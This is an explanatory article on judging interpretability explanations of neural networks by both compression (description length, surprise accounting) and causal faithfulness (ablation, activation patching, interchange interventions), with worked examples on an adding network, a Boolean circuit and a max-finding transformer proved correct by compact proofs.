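# Judging interpretability claims by compression and causal faithfulness together

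## What it means to judge an explanation of a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the arithmetic and a training procedure. Training then sets the numbers, and nobody plans how the finished network will solve its task. To find out how it does, researchers have to work backwards by measuring the network, interfering with it and proposing an explanation. An explanation is a simpler object, such as an algorithm, an English sentence or a short list of the parts that matter, that they claim accounts for what the network does.

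Anyone who offers an explanation of a neural network claims that it describes the causes of the network's behaviour and that it is much shorter than the network, since otherwise one could read the network instead. Researchers can measure both properties, and an explanation can do very well on one and badly on the other.

### The parts of a network and claims about them

A network's weights are the numbers set during training. They stay the same for every input, and a large language model has billions of them. The network's activations are the temporary numbers it computes from each input on the way to the output. The computation runs in stages, called layers, and each layer works on the activations that the previous layer produced.

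Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes two kinds of component that write to this stream. Attention heads mostly move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the tokens around it and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at each position separately. Every component adds its output to the stream, so a researcher can easily remove or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

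A typical interpretability claim is that one attention head copies a name from earlier in the sentence, or that some two dozen heads, out of well over a hundred, carry out a task together. Researchers call such a subset of components and connections a circuit. The evidence for these claims varies in strength, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a chatbot's refusals. If certain activations correlate with the model refusing a request, a researcher can conclude only that refusal is readable from their layer. If the researcher changes those activations and the model then refuses more often, the evidence supports the causal claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It still does not establish that these activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on unfamiliar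 prompts.

### Matching the outputs and matching the causes

Suppose a small network receives three digits, *a*, *b* and *c*, and returns their sum. A lookup table that lists the network's answer to each of the 1,000 possible inputs has perfect behavioural fidelity, which is agreement between an explanation's outputs and the network's on ordinary inputs. Yet the table doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers. The same table would fit a network that adds *a* and *b* first, one that adds *b* and *c* first, and one that has memorised the answers. Further testing of inputs and outputs can't tell these networks apart, because the table already covers every input. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that networks that return the same answer to every input may reach it in different ways.

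Causal faithfulness is the stricter standard. An explanation meets it if it still agrees with the network after someone changes matching internal parts of both. Terminology varies. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use "behavioural faithfulness" for agreement between outputs and "explanatory faithfulness" when the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's activations layer by layer. Explanatory faithfulness is close to causal faithfulness but not the same, because its definition compares intermediate values without requiring anyone to change them.

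The difference matters when someone wants to use the explanation for more than reproducing known cases. The table doesn't help an engineer who plans to delete a layer or correct one unwanted behavior without affecting others.

### Description length

Shortness needs a unit, and the usual one is the bit. The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to state it in a chosen code. The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing between hypotheses. In its simplest form, which Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, calls the crude or two-part version, one prefers the hypothesis that minimises

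L(data) = L(hypothesis) + L(data given hypothesis).

A sender who wants a receiver to have the data exactly may first transmit a hypothesis that makes the rest of the message shorter. The first term is the number of bits needed to transmit that hypothesis. The second is the number of bits needed to supply whatever information about the data is still missing, which is large when the hypothesis fits badly and needs many corrections. If the hypothesis assigns probabilities, the standard value of the second term is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to what actually happened. An outcome with an assigned probability of one half takes one bit, and an outcome with an assigned probability of one eighth takes three.

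Grünwald illustrates this with a scatter of points on a graph. A straight line has a short description but misses the pattern, so the corrections are long. A curve wiggly enough to pass through every point needs no corrections, but listing all its coefficients makes its description long, and it fits the noise along with the pattern. The combined length of the description and the corrections is smallest for a curve somewhere in between.

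The data that an explanation of a network must account for are the network's own outputs, including its mistakes. In the adding network, sums run from 0 to 27, so each answer takes five bits. The receiver already has the list of inputs, so the complete lookup table takes 5,000 bits. The formula *a+b+c* has five characters and takes 40 bits at eight bits a character. If the network never errs, the sender needs to send only the formula. If it gets ten sums wrong, the sender adds ten corrections, each with ten bits to identify the input and five to give the network's actual answer, for a total of 190 bits, plus a few more to say how many corrections follow.

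The description takes only 40 bits because both parties already share a language in which "+" means addition. This dependence on a shared language is a weakness of the method. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the choice of code threatens to make the result arbitrary. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages provably changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant, however long the data. But when there is little data, that constant can be larger than the difference between the hypotheses being compared. Networks add another difficulty because their weights are continuous numbers, which the sender has to round before transmitting. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that the chosen precision shifts the balance between the two terms.

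The two extreme cases are using the whole network as its own explanation and giving an empty explanation. The whole network is perfectly faithful, both in its outputs and under any intervention, because it is the object being explained. For a model with a billion 16-bit weights, this explanation is 16 billion bits long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, calls the network's full computational trace on an input the "straightforward explanation" and grants that it is causal and falsifiable. It still fails as an explanation because it doesn't help anyone understand the network. The empty explanation is zero bits long, the shortest possible, but leaves every output unexplained.

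The two-part code handles both extremes sensibly in the adding example, where the short formula wins easily. But the formula takes 40 bits whether the network really adds the digits or has memorised 1,000 answers, because the outputs are the same in both cases. When the data consist only of ordinary outputs, description length measures brevity and behavioural fidelity but not causal faithfulness. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose one of several formal schemes for combining the criteria, and they suggest addressing this problem by also measuring the mismatch on data from interventions.

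A short description also isn't guaranteed to be understandable, because bits measure only its length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding closely to compression, but they observe that a zip file gives a reader no obvious insight that the original file did not.

### Intervening on a running network

An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal value, connection or weight while the network runs. Researchers can set any internal number to any value, rerun the same input and compare the results, an advantage most scientists lack.

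The bluntest intervention is ablation, which is meant to remove a part's contribution. The researcher might set the part's output to zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and then test whether the network still has the ability being studied. If it doesn't, the ability depended on that part. Ablation doesn't show exactly what the part contributed, because an activation usually carries several kinds of information at once and ablation removes all of them.

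Activation patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with the value it took in another, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". The model's activations reflect that the text is English, that it states a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum. To find where the landmark matters, a researcher saves the activations from a run on "The Louvre is in", then reruns the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its saved value. If the model's preference moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Language and sentence form cannot account for the shift because they are the same in both prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt would instead show where the model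 represents the language.

The direction of the patch also matters, because a study that patches in only one direction can miss important parts. Copying a value from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether the original value was necessary for the behaviour. Copying a value from the normal run into the altered one tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show the difference with a toy case in which a component C fires only if A and B both fire. Spoiling either A or B breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring only one of them does nothing because the other is still wrong, so the sufficiency test finds neither. If C instead fires when either A or B does, the results reverse. Spoiling one has no effect because the other still makes C fire, while restoring either one is enough to bring the behaviour back.

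Interchange interventions use the same operation, and some authors treat the two names as synonyms. In an interchange test, however, the researcher starts with a proposed algorithm, makes the matching swap in it, and checks whether the network's behavior matches the algorithm's.

### One interchange worked by hand

An example adapted from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the adding network again. The claim is that the network first computes *a+b*, holds the result at some internal location, and then adds *c*. To test this, we take a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which the network correctly returns 6, and a source input, (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, we replace the base's intermediate sum, 1+2, with the source's, 4+5, and keep the base's *c*, which gives a prediction of 9+3 = 12. We then run the network on the base while overwriting the chosen location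 with the activations it had on the source. If the network returns 12, the claim passes the test.

Passing this test is weak evidence, because the swap would also have given 12 if the location held *b+c* (1+5+6) or *a+c* (4+2+6). The results match because each digit of the source is three more than the corresponding digit of the base. A source of (4, 7, 9) would give a different result for each possibility.

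| What the location really holds | Network's output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a+b* | 4 + 7 + 3 = 14 |
| *a+c* | 4 + 2 + 9 = 15 |
| *b+c* | 1 + 7 + 9 = 17 |
| the complete sum | 20 |
| nothing the network uses | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require agreement for every pair of inputs, of which the adding network has a million. Real networks seldom agree with the algorithm on all pairs, so researchers report the proportion. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the percentage of aligned swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Even a location that plays no part in the computation can score above zero. Swapping its contents leaves the network's answer unchanged, and that answer matches the prediction whenever base and source have the same *a+b*. For random digits, this occurs in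 6.7 per cent of pairs, and chance agreement can be far more common when there are only two possible outputs.

To align an algorithm with a network, someone has to choose an alignment map, which specifies which internal values of the network correspond to which variable of the algorithm. The value of *a+b* may be spread across hundreds of neurons, and researchers usually have to search for it, so a score always belongs to an algorithm together with a particular map. The swapped-in values come from real inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that the input and the algorithm together determine what such a value should mean, whereas an arbitrary setting of the neurons may mean nothing.

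Pîslar and colleagues also identify a loophole. An algorithm with no internal variables, such as "return the sum" or the 1,000-row table, has nothing to swap, so no interchange can contradict it. They call such an algorithm trivially faithful and without content. An explanation with more steps could be wrong in more ways, so a high score means little unless we know how many ways the explanation could have failed.

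### Comparing explanations on both criteria

Exact agreement is a suitable test for a network that returns a sum. A language model returns a probability for every possible next token, so researchers often compare whole distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. In bits, it equals the average extra length of a message encoded with a code built for the wrong distribution.

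Often no single explanation is both the shortest and the most faithful. Suppose one explanation of 100 bits agrees with the network on 70 per cent of swaps, another of 1,000 bits agrees on 95 per cent, and a third of 1,200 bits agrees on 90 per cent. There is no reason to choose the third, because the second is both shorter and more faithful. The choice between the first two depends on what the explanation is for. Those two form the Pareto frontier, the set of explanations that no rival beats on one criterion without doing worse on the other. The idea of such a trade-off is older than most work on circuits. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced a method for explaining single predictions of any classifier, set a measure of infidelity against a measure of complexity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) relays a proposal to judge explanations along the whole curve between maximum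 faithfulness and minimum complexity, rather than at a single point.

Each point on the curve is a measurement made under particular conditions. A robustness check repeats the measurement after changing conditions that should not matter if the claim is true. Barez and colleagues list different random seeds, small changes to settings and paraphrased inputs. If a circuit for recalling capital cities disappears when the question is reworded, the claim is doubtful, or at least much narrower than it seemed.

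A sensitivity analysis systematically records how the result changes as the analyst's choices vary, including choices that *should* matter. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats a fidelity score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. On that view, replacing zero ablation with mean ablation changes the quantity being measured, so a different score need not be a failure. To measure variation across settings, Barez and colleagues propose subtracting the lowest score from the highest and dividing by the average. If a study's headline score is 0.9 and two other reasonable settings give 0.8 and 0.4, the spread is 0.5 on an average of 0.7, or about 71 per cent. Whether that undermines the claim depends on whether it was meant to hold under all three settings or only under the one that produced 0.9.

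## An explanation of a Boolean circuit, costed in bits

The arithmetic is easiest to follow on a Boolean circuit, which has no continuous weights to round. Its inputs are each TRUE or FALSE, and they pass through gates. An AND gate returns TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate returns TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a single value. The worked example in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs. Jacob Hilton wrote the post for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do.

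The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same eight inputs. Within each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those results, and one gate combines the remaining two. A final gate joins the halves. NOT gates sit on some of the wires, apparently at random. The circuit returns TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

The Center's method, surprise accounting, scores an explanation of that fact with a simple sum:

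total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the phenomenon given the explanation.

The first term adds bits for each fact about the circuit that the explanation relies on and that could have been false. A fact with an even chance of being true adds one bit. The second term works as it does in the two-part code. Hilton compares the sum to the Bayesian information criterion, a standard statistical score that penalises a model for its number of parameters.

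An explanation can be scored without being a proof. The Center uses what it calls heuristic explanations, which are best guesses made by assuming there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is the sensible estimate until someone finds a pattern. The Center prefers such guesses to proofs for large networks because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts.

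### From 256 bits to 23

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so specifying the phenomenon takes 256 bits. The explanation takes 0 bits, for a total of 256 bits.

A first improvement is to state that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit because it could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs returns TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise. Over 256 inputs that makes 106.25 bits, and adding the bit for the gate gives a total of about 107.25.

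The next explanation describes where the NOT gates are. Every wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the first layer of gates, exactly one wire in each pair has a NOT gate. At every later layer, including the final gate, either both wires have one or neither does. The first gates in the bottom half therefore receive the opposite values from their counterparts in the top half, so the two sets of inputs have a correlation of −1.

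The types of the gates determine how much of that correlation remains, and this explanation treats each type as a coin toss. If one gate of a pair is an AND and the other an OR, their outputs are again exact opposites. Two ANDs never return TRUE together and two ORs do so half the time, which averages to a quarter of the time, the same as for two unrelated coins. Each layer therefore halves the correlation, leaving −0.125 at the final gate. This raises the chance of a TRUE output from 0.75 to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, which leaves 91.17 bits unexplained. The explanation takes 16 bits, one for each of the 15 pairs of wires and one for the final OR, so the total is about 107.17 bits.

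The last step is to compare the AND and OR gates. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. By De Morgan's laws, "not both *a* and *b*" means the same as "not *a*, or not *b*", so swapping the gate type and reversing the inputs reverses the output. A two-input version of the circuit would be

(*a* AND *b*) OR (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*),

where the second bracket is the exact negation of the first. One of them must always be TRUE. The same holds for the full circuit, so the output is certain and the second term falls to zero. The seven pairs of gates add seven bits to the earlier 16, and the total is 23.

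### Why a useless-looking step can matter

The mirror argument fails without the pattern of NOT gates, even though that pattern looks worthless on its score alone. It takes 15 bits to state and saves 15.08. The table includes one combination that Hilton does not score, the pattern of AND and OR gates without the pattern of NOT gates. Under the same assumptions, this combination saves nothing, because random NOT gates would on average eliminate any relation between the halves.

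| Facts pointed out | Cost of the facts | Left unexplained | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR and NOT pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Final OR and AND/OR pattern | 8 | 106.25 | 114.25 |
| All three | 23 | 0 | 23 |

If a researcher saw the gate pattern first, adding it to the explanation would raise the total by seven bits, and a researcher who rejected every step that raised the total would discard half of the right answer. The score is a fair way to compare finished explanations, but it can go badly wrong as a filter on unfinished ones. This matters for the Center's plans because Hilton proposes to write down a generic explanation with adjustable parameters and let gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains networks, minimise its total surprise. A search that moves in small steps could stall at 107 bits even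 with an 84-bit improvement close by.

### Whether 23 bits is the minimum

Hilton argues that nobody should expect to find an explanation with less than 23 bits of total surprise, because of how the circuit was built. Hilton chose the top half at random, copied it, negated the copy using De Morgan's laws and joined the two with an OR gate. This procedure determined seven gates and 14 NOT settings in the bottom half, the final OR, and the match between the two wires leading into it, which makes 23 yes-or-no choices. More generally, if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the phenomenon, there is no reason to expect a better explanation, barring a fluke or accidental redundancy in the construction.

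The explanation has some redundancy, because the circuit can always return TRUE without its halves being exact opposites. In the two-input version, (*a* OR *b*) OR (NOT *a* OR NOT *b*) is also TRUE for every input, and of the four ways to choose the two inner gates, only AND with AND fails. The explanation therefore only needs to specify that the pair avoids this combination. A random pair would avoid it three times in four, so specifying this takes 0.415 bits, compared with a whole bit for "the gates are opposites". The same reasoning covers all seven pairs in the large circuit, except that the combination to avoid is OR with OR when an odd number of NOT gates lies between the pair and the output. The other 16 bits are unchanged, so the total drops to about 18.9. Matching the amount of optimisation is a good reason to stop looking for a shorter explanation, but one may still exist.

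The same comparison applies when a network has memorised a list and the proposed explanation of its answers is a lookup table. Hilton says an explanation based on how the network generalises may well have a lower total in bits, but if none does, the table is good enough.

### The price of a gate

In the comments on the post, a reader asked why the final OR gate takes only one bit to specify. That count assumes that ANDs and ORs are equally likely and that no other gate was possible. It also leaves out the almost four bits needed to identify which of the 15 gates is meant. The author agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The bit counts implicitly treat the circuit as drawn from a reference class, an imagined population of circuits in which every gate is a random AND or OR and every wire into a gate either has a NOT or doesn't. The author called this arbitrariness an obstacle to making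 the method formal and said that a forthcoming paper would discuss the problem but not solve it.

The bit counts depend heavily on the choice of class. Suppose the class also contained XOR gates, which return TRUE when exactly one input is TRUE, and all three gate types were equally common. Specifying the final OR would then take 1.58 bits. A pair with one AND and one OR would occur by chance two times in nine, so specifying it would take 2.17 bits, and the full mirror explanation of the same circuit would take about 32 bits. Using the NOT pattern would add more than 14 bits to the total, whereas under the original class it saved a fraction of a bit. The full explanation keeps its large advantage under either class, so only that advantage is trustworthy here.

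This is a familiar problem with choosing a code, and another reader asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length (MDL). The author answered that the two share a basic idea but have different purposes. MDL selects a model for a set of data. If the data are the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, MDL would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and returns TRUE, or "*x* OR NOT *x*" if it had to use gates. A heuristic explanation has to account for why the given circuit, with all its gates, behaves as it does.

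### What the count tests causally

In surprise accounting, an explanation consists of statements about the circuit's wiring, and false statements are not allowed, however short they are. This requirement gives the method an advantage over a code for outputs alone, which can't distinguish a network that adds from one that has memorised the sums.

However, the method doesn't involve any interventions. Hilton could read the gates off a diagram, which nobody can do with a trained network. An intervention would distinguish the two competing explanations of the circuit. In the two-input version, when both inputs are TRUE, the first bracket is TRUE and the second is FALSE. If we overwrite the first bracket's value with FALSE, the value it would have had on another input, the circuit returns FALSE. The mirror explanation predicts this result, but the rule "always return TRUE" doesn't, even though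 it fits all the ordinary outputs.

Interventions also show which facts are necessary for the behaviour. Changing the OR in the second bracket to an AND makes the circuit return FALSE whenever *a* and *b* differ. But in the equally valid circuit (*a* OR *b*) OR (NOT *a* AND NOT *b*), changing the AND to an OR does not affect the output. The 23-bit explanation uses one bit for the gate pair in both cases. Its facts are jointly sufficient for the output, but its length does not show whether each is necessary.

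The default assumption adds a further risk in a trained network. Hilton gives the example of an image network in which one neuron that detects curves feeds a later one. The weights between them suggest that the first drives the second, but a third neuron might cancel its effect. A heuristic explanation assumes that no such neuron exists until someone points it out. The assumption may be reasonable, but checking it requires searching for the missing neuron or experimenting on the running network.

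### From the toy circuit to trained networks

For the circuit, one can establish the fact to be explained by checking every input. A real network has far too many inputs for that, and the author suggested in the comments that researchers could start from samples instead. If researchers knew only that the circuit returns TRUE on at least 99 per cent of inputs, the mirror explanation would probably still be the best one, and it would show that the true figure is 100 per cent.

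The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) later applied the count to very small trained networks. One has ten parameters, receives two numbers and outputs the position of the smaller. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. The analysis divides the possible inputs into six regions, and in each region the network compares weighted versions of the two numbers. Checking the signs of the parameters and the sizes of four of them takes 14 bits. Checking which weight is larger in four of the regions takes four more. Checking that the weights agree to within one part in 2¹¹ in the other two regions takes about 11 bits per region. The full explanation takes around 40 bits and leaves almost nothing unexplained, because the calculation also predicts the error rate.

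The Center defines full understanding as a total no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that selected the network. For the ten-parameter network, it says only that 40 bits "plausibly matches" that number. The Center is in a weaker position than Hilton was with the circuit, because training leaves no list of the choices it fixed. It thinks it more or less understands a network of 32 parameters, but not one of 432. Researchers there worked out what five of the larger network's 16 hidden neurons do and used this to build a better network by hand, but they could not use it to estimate the trained network's accuracy adequately.

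Full understanding in this sense is no longer the Center's main target. In *ARC progress update* (2025), Eric Neyman describes the new goal as an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The explanation given to the algorithm may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people. Brevity therefore matters much less, although Neyman suggests compression as a possible route to such algorithms.

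Researchers have made solid progress on networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) describe each layer's activations by their averages, correlations and higher-order statistics, then use the weights to calculate the same statistics for the next layer. They do this without running any inputs through the network. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. But random networks are the easy case for this approach, because it assumes that any structure left out of the description is absent, and Wu and colleagues list trained networks as an open problem. The programme depends on two claims, which Paul Christiano assesses in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation,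 is very likely. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding such an explanation is not much harder than training the network.

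## A transformer that finds a maximum, explained by proofs

Unlike a heuristic explanation, a proof doesn't depend on default assumptions that may turn out to be false. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to measure how well they understood a small trained transformer. Someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input, and better knowledge should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. The Alignment Research Center, which funded the project, uses a similar pair of terms in its surprise accounting but counts both in bits.

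### The network and how it finds the answer

The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, and on average the copies answered 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs correctly.

The team first studied one copy with ordinary interpretability methods and then checked the findings on the rest. The network produces its answer at the last of the four positions. There, the attention head gives each number a score that rises with its size and hardly depends on which number is in the last position. Increasing a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, so 50 gets over 200,000 times the weight of 40. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates the output.

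The order of the numbers and a direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, have only small effects. Setting the effect of order on the attention scores to zero raised average accuracy from 99.92 to 99.93 per cent.

### The verifier

To turn this account into a proof, the researchers write a verifier, a program that takes the network's weights and any explanation it needs, and returns a lower bound on the network's true accuracy. A separate pen-and-paper proof shows that the bound is valid for any weights. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, add that the bound must hold even when the explanation is false. Otherwise, the explanation "this network is always right" could get a perfect score.

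The complete proof consists of a written argument and a record of every step the program takes on the given weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure proof length by the estimated number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications the program performs. This measure excludes the time people spend finding the explanation.

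This measure differs from description length. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *40* (2025), Jason Gross points out that a compact proof compresses the work of running the network on every input, not the network itself. An explanation with more numbers than the network could still shorten the proof if it left less work for each input.

The other axis is the tightness of the bound, which is the certified accuracy divided by the true accuracy. A proof that certifies everything the network gets right scores 1. A program that returns zero for every network is also a valid verifier and takes almost no compute, but its bound is "vacuous". A verifier that uses no understanding of the network can run it on some fraction of the inputs, such as half, and certify at most that fraction. An explanation has to give a tighter bound than this for the same amount of compute.

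### From brute force to the shortest proofs

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and takes about 140 trillion operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the cases to check by 64.

The next proof needs only a little knowledge of the network's structure. In the input 12, 50, 7, 30, the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and 12 and 7 are distractors. Because the head outputs a weighted average, the two distractors together can do no more harm than the worse one would do if it filled both places. The verifier therefore checks only inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and copies of at most one other, in the least favourable order. If the network gets all the relevant simplified inputs right, it must get the original right too. The number of combinations now grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however long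 the input is. This "cubic" proof takes about 34 million operations and certifies 95.3 per cent accuracy.

With less than cubic computation, the verifier can't examine every combination of three numbers, so the account of attention becomes useful. Numbers well below the largest get very little weight. The verifier groups them together and assumes that the head copies whichever of them would most hurt the model's answer. It also treats the direct path separately, using its worst value across all possible last numbers. This proof is about 16 times shorter than the cubic one, but it certifies only 70.2 per cent.

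Considering parts separately can produce worst cases that no input could cause. Suppose one contribution to the output is a quantity between 0 and 10 and another is its negative, so their sum is always zero. A verifier that minimises each separately gets 0 and −10, for a total of −10. Gross and colleagues reduce this underestimate by moving the average effect of the shared quantity from one contribution to the other before they minimise. Without this step, the bound drops from 70.2 to 34.9 per cent.

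The most compressed proofs also avoid calculating the full 64-by-64 table of attention scores. Almost all of that table follows a single pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the number being scored. The table is therefore close to "rank one", with a main component about 620 times as large as the next. The verifier calculates the main pattern exactly and bounds the remainder. The team tested 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic proof.

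| Strategy | Growth of cost with number of values *v* | Operations | Mean certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | *v*⁵ | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | *v*³ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | *v*² | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, main attention pattern plus remainder | *v*² | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with the remainder never multiplied out | *v*² | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

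### Results across 151 networks

Shorter proofs gave looser bounds, but the loss was small relative to the computation saved. Brute force takes about four million times as much computation as the cubic proof, whose accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The saving grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer lists or larger ranges of numbers. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified an accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent on average.

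The last column of the table, unexplained dimensionality, is the team's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers that the verifier still has to look up, assuming the structure described by the explanation is correct. Brute force treats the network as one table with 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof uses five smaller tables with a total of 12,800 numbers, or about 2¹⁴.

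Proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions were generally shorter, which Gross and colleagues take as a sign that short proofs require understanding. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures rise with the number of cases the verifier has to check and so would be partly correlated anyway. The correlation is also weak among the sub-cubic proofs, where using the main attention pattern halves the number of unexplained dimensions (by the rounded counts) but doubles the number of operations.

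A better test holds the proof strategy fixed and compares networks. The single attention pattern fits some of the 151 networks more closely than others, as measured by the ratio of the table's largest component to its second-largest. Networks with a closer fit got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. In the variant with the clearest trend, tightness rises from about 0.54 to 0.58 as the ratio increases from 500 to 700. The ratio accounts for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness between networks in that variant, and for between 22 and 42 per cent in the networks trained on other lists. More faithful explanations seem to give better guarantees, although other factors usually account for most of the variation.

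Across all strategies together, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. The proofs that use the most understanding are also the most compressed, and compression loses information.

The method is an unusually severe causal test. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts of the network to the values that would hurt performance most, and the resulting guarantee covers every input. But the guarantee is about accuracy, so it supports only the parts of the explanation that the proof uses. For example, the network's attention scores rise almost linearly as the numbers get larger, but none of the proofs uses this fact, so a tight bound is not evidence for it.

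### How small errors add up

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices of weights. After Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from each matrix, what remained looked like noise. In one network they examined closely, the combined remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the remainder is too small to reverse the order of even consecutive numbers such as 40 and 41.

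Multiplying out the four matrices shows this immediately, but the shortest proofs are meant to avoid that work. Without it, a verifier has only the sizes of the separate remainders and must allow for the worst possible combination. Each entry in a product of these matrices can be a sum of 32 terms. If each term is randomly 1 or −1, most of them cancel and the sum is typically around 5.7 in magnitude, but a worst-case bound has to allow for 32. Over three multiplications in a row, a gap like this grows from a factor of 5.7 to about 180.

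For the remainder whose true effect is 1.85, the bounds were as follows.

| What the verifier calculates | Bound on the effect |
|---|---|
| Part of the product, then a worst case for the rest | 5.67 |
| The largest component of each matrix | 43 |
| A worst case carried through one matrix at a time | 97 |
| The overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

A bound of 97 means the verifier can't rule out that a number 13 below the largest gets a higher score. The largest of four random numbers is at least 14 above every smaller one only about 40 per cent of the time. This explains most of the fall in certified accuracy to 31.6 per cent for the strategy that uses this bound. A bound of 2,732 exceeds the whole difference in score between 0 and 63, so the proof guarantees almost nothing.

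For such a small network, one could multiply out the matrices. Gross explains in the AXRP interview that this stops working in larger networks because they have non-linear steps between the matrices. A verifier then has to consider all the ways those steps might interact, which can take as much work as running every input.

### Proof or best estimate

The Alignment Research Center concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for worst cases, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour, and each of these interactions adds an error term. The underlying problem is that it is generally hard to prove that something lacks structure. Physicists expect a gas to spread through a room, and cryptographers treat the output of a good hash function as random, but proofs of formal versions of these claims seem out of reach.

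Gross and colleagues instead interpret loose bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding that better interpretability could fill. In the interview, Gross says that no fundamental obstacle to scaling has appeared so far. Researchers could fine-tune a network to suppress noise that does nothing. Noise from other circuits doing useful work is harder to handle, because researchers can't simply delete it. Gross suggests rearranging such a network so that its parts systematically avoid interfering with each other, not just on average.

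The disagreement is about whether the noise stays small for a reason other than chance. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short, understandable reason exists. If so, a bound is loose more because a proof requires certainty than because researchers don't understand the network. The attention scores support the Center's view, since the researchers knew the main pattern and could see that the remainder was harmless, yet the proofs that needed the least computation still failed.

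As an alternative to proof, *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Gabriel Wu, 2024) estimates the probability that a network of the same design gives to the right answer when it receives ten different numbers. For each possible answer, the estimator summarises the likely attention scores in ten equal bins, works out the attention weights from them, then the output scores, and finally the probability. Where Wu doesn't know how two quantities are related, the method assumes they are independent. The calculation takes about three seconds.

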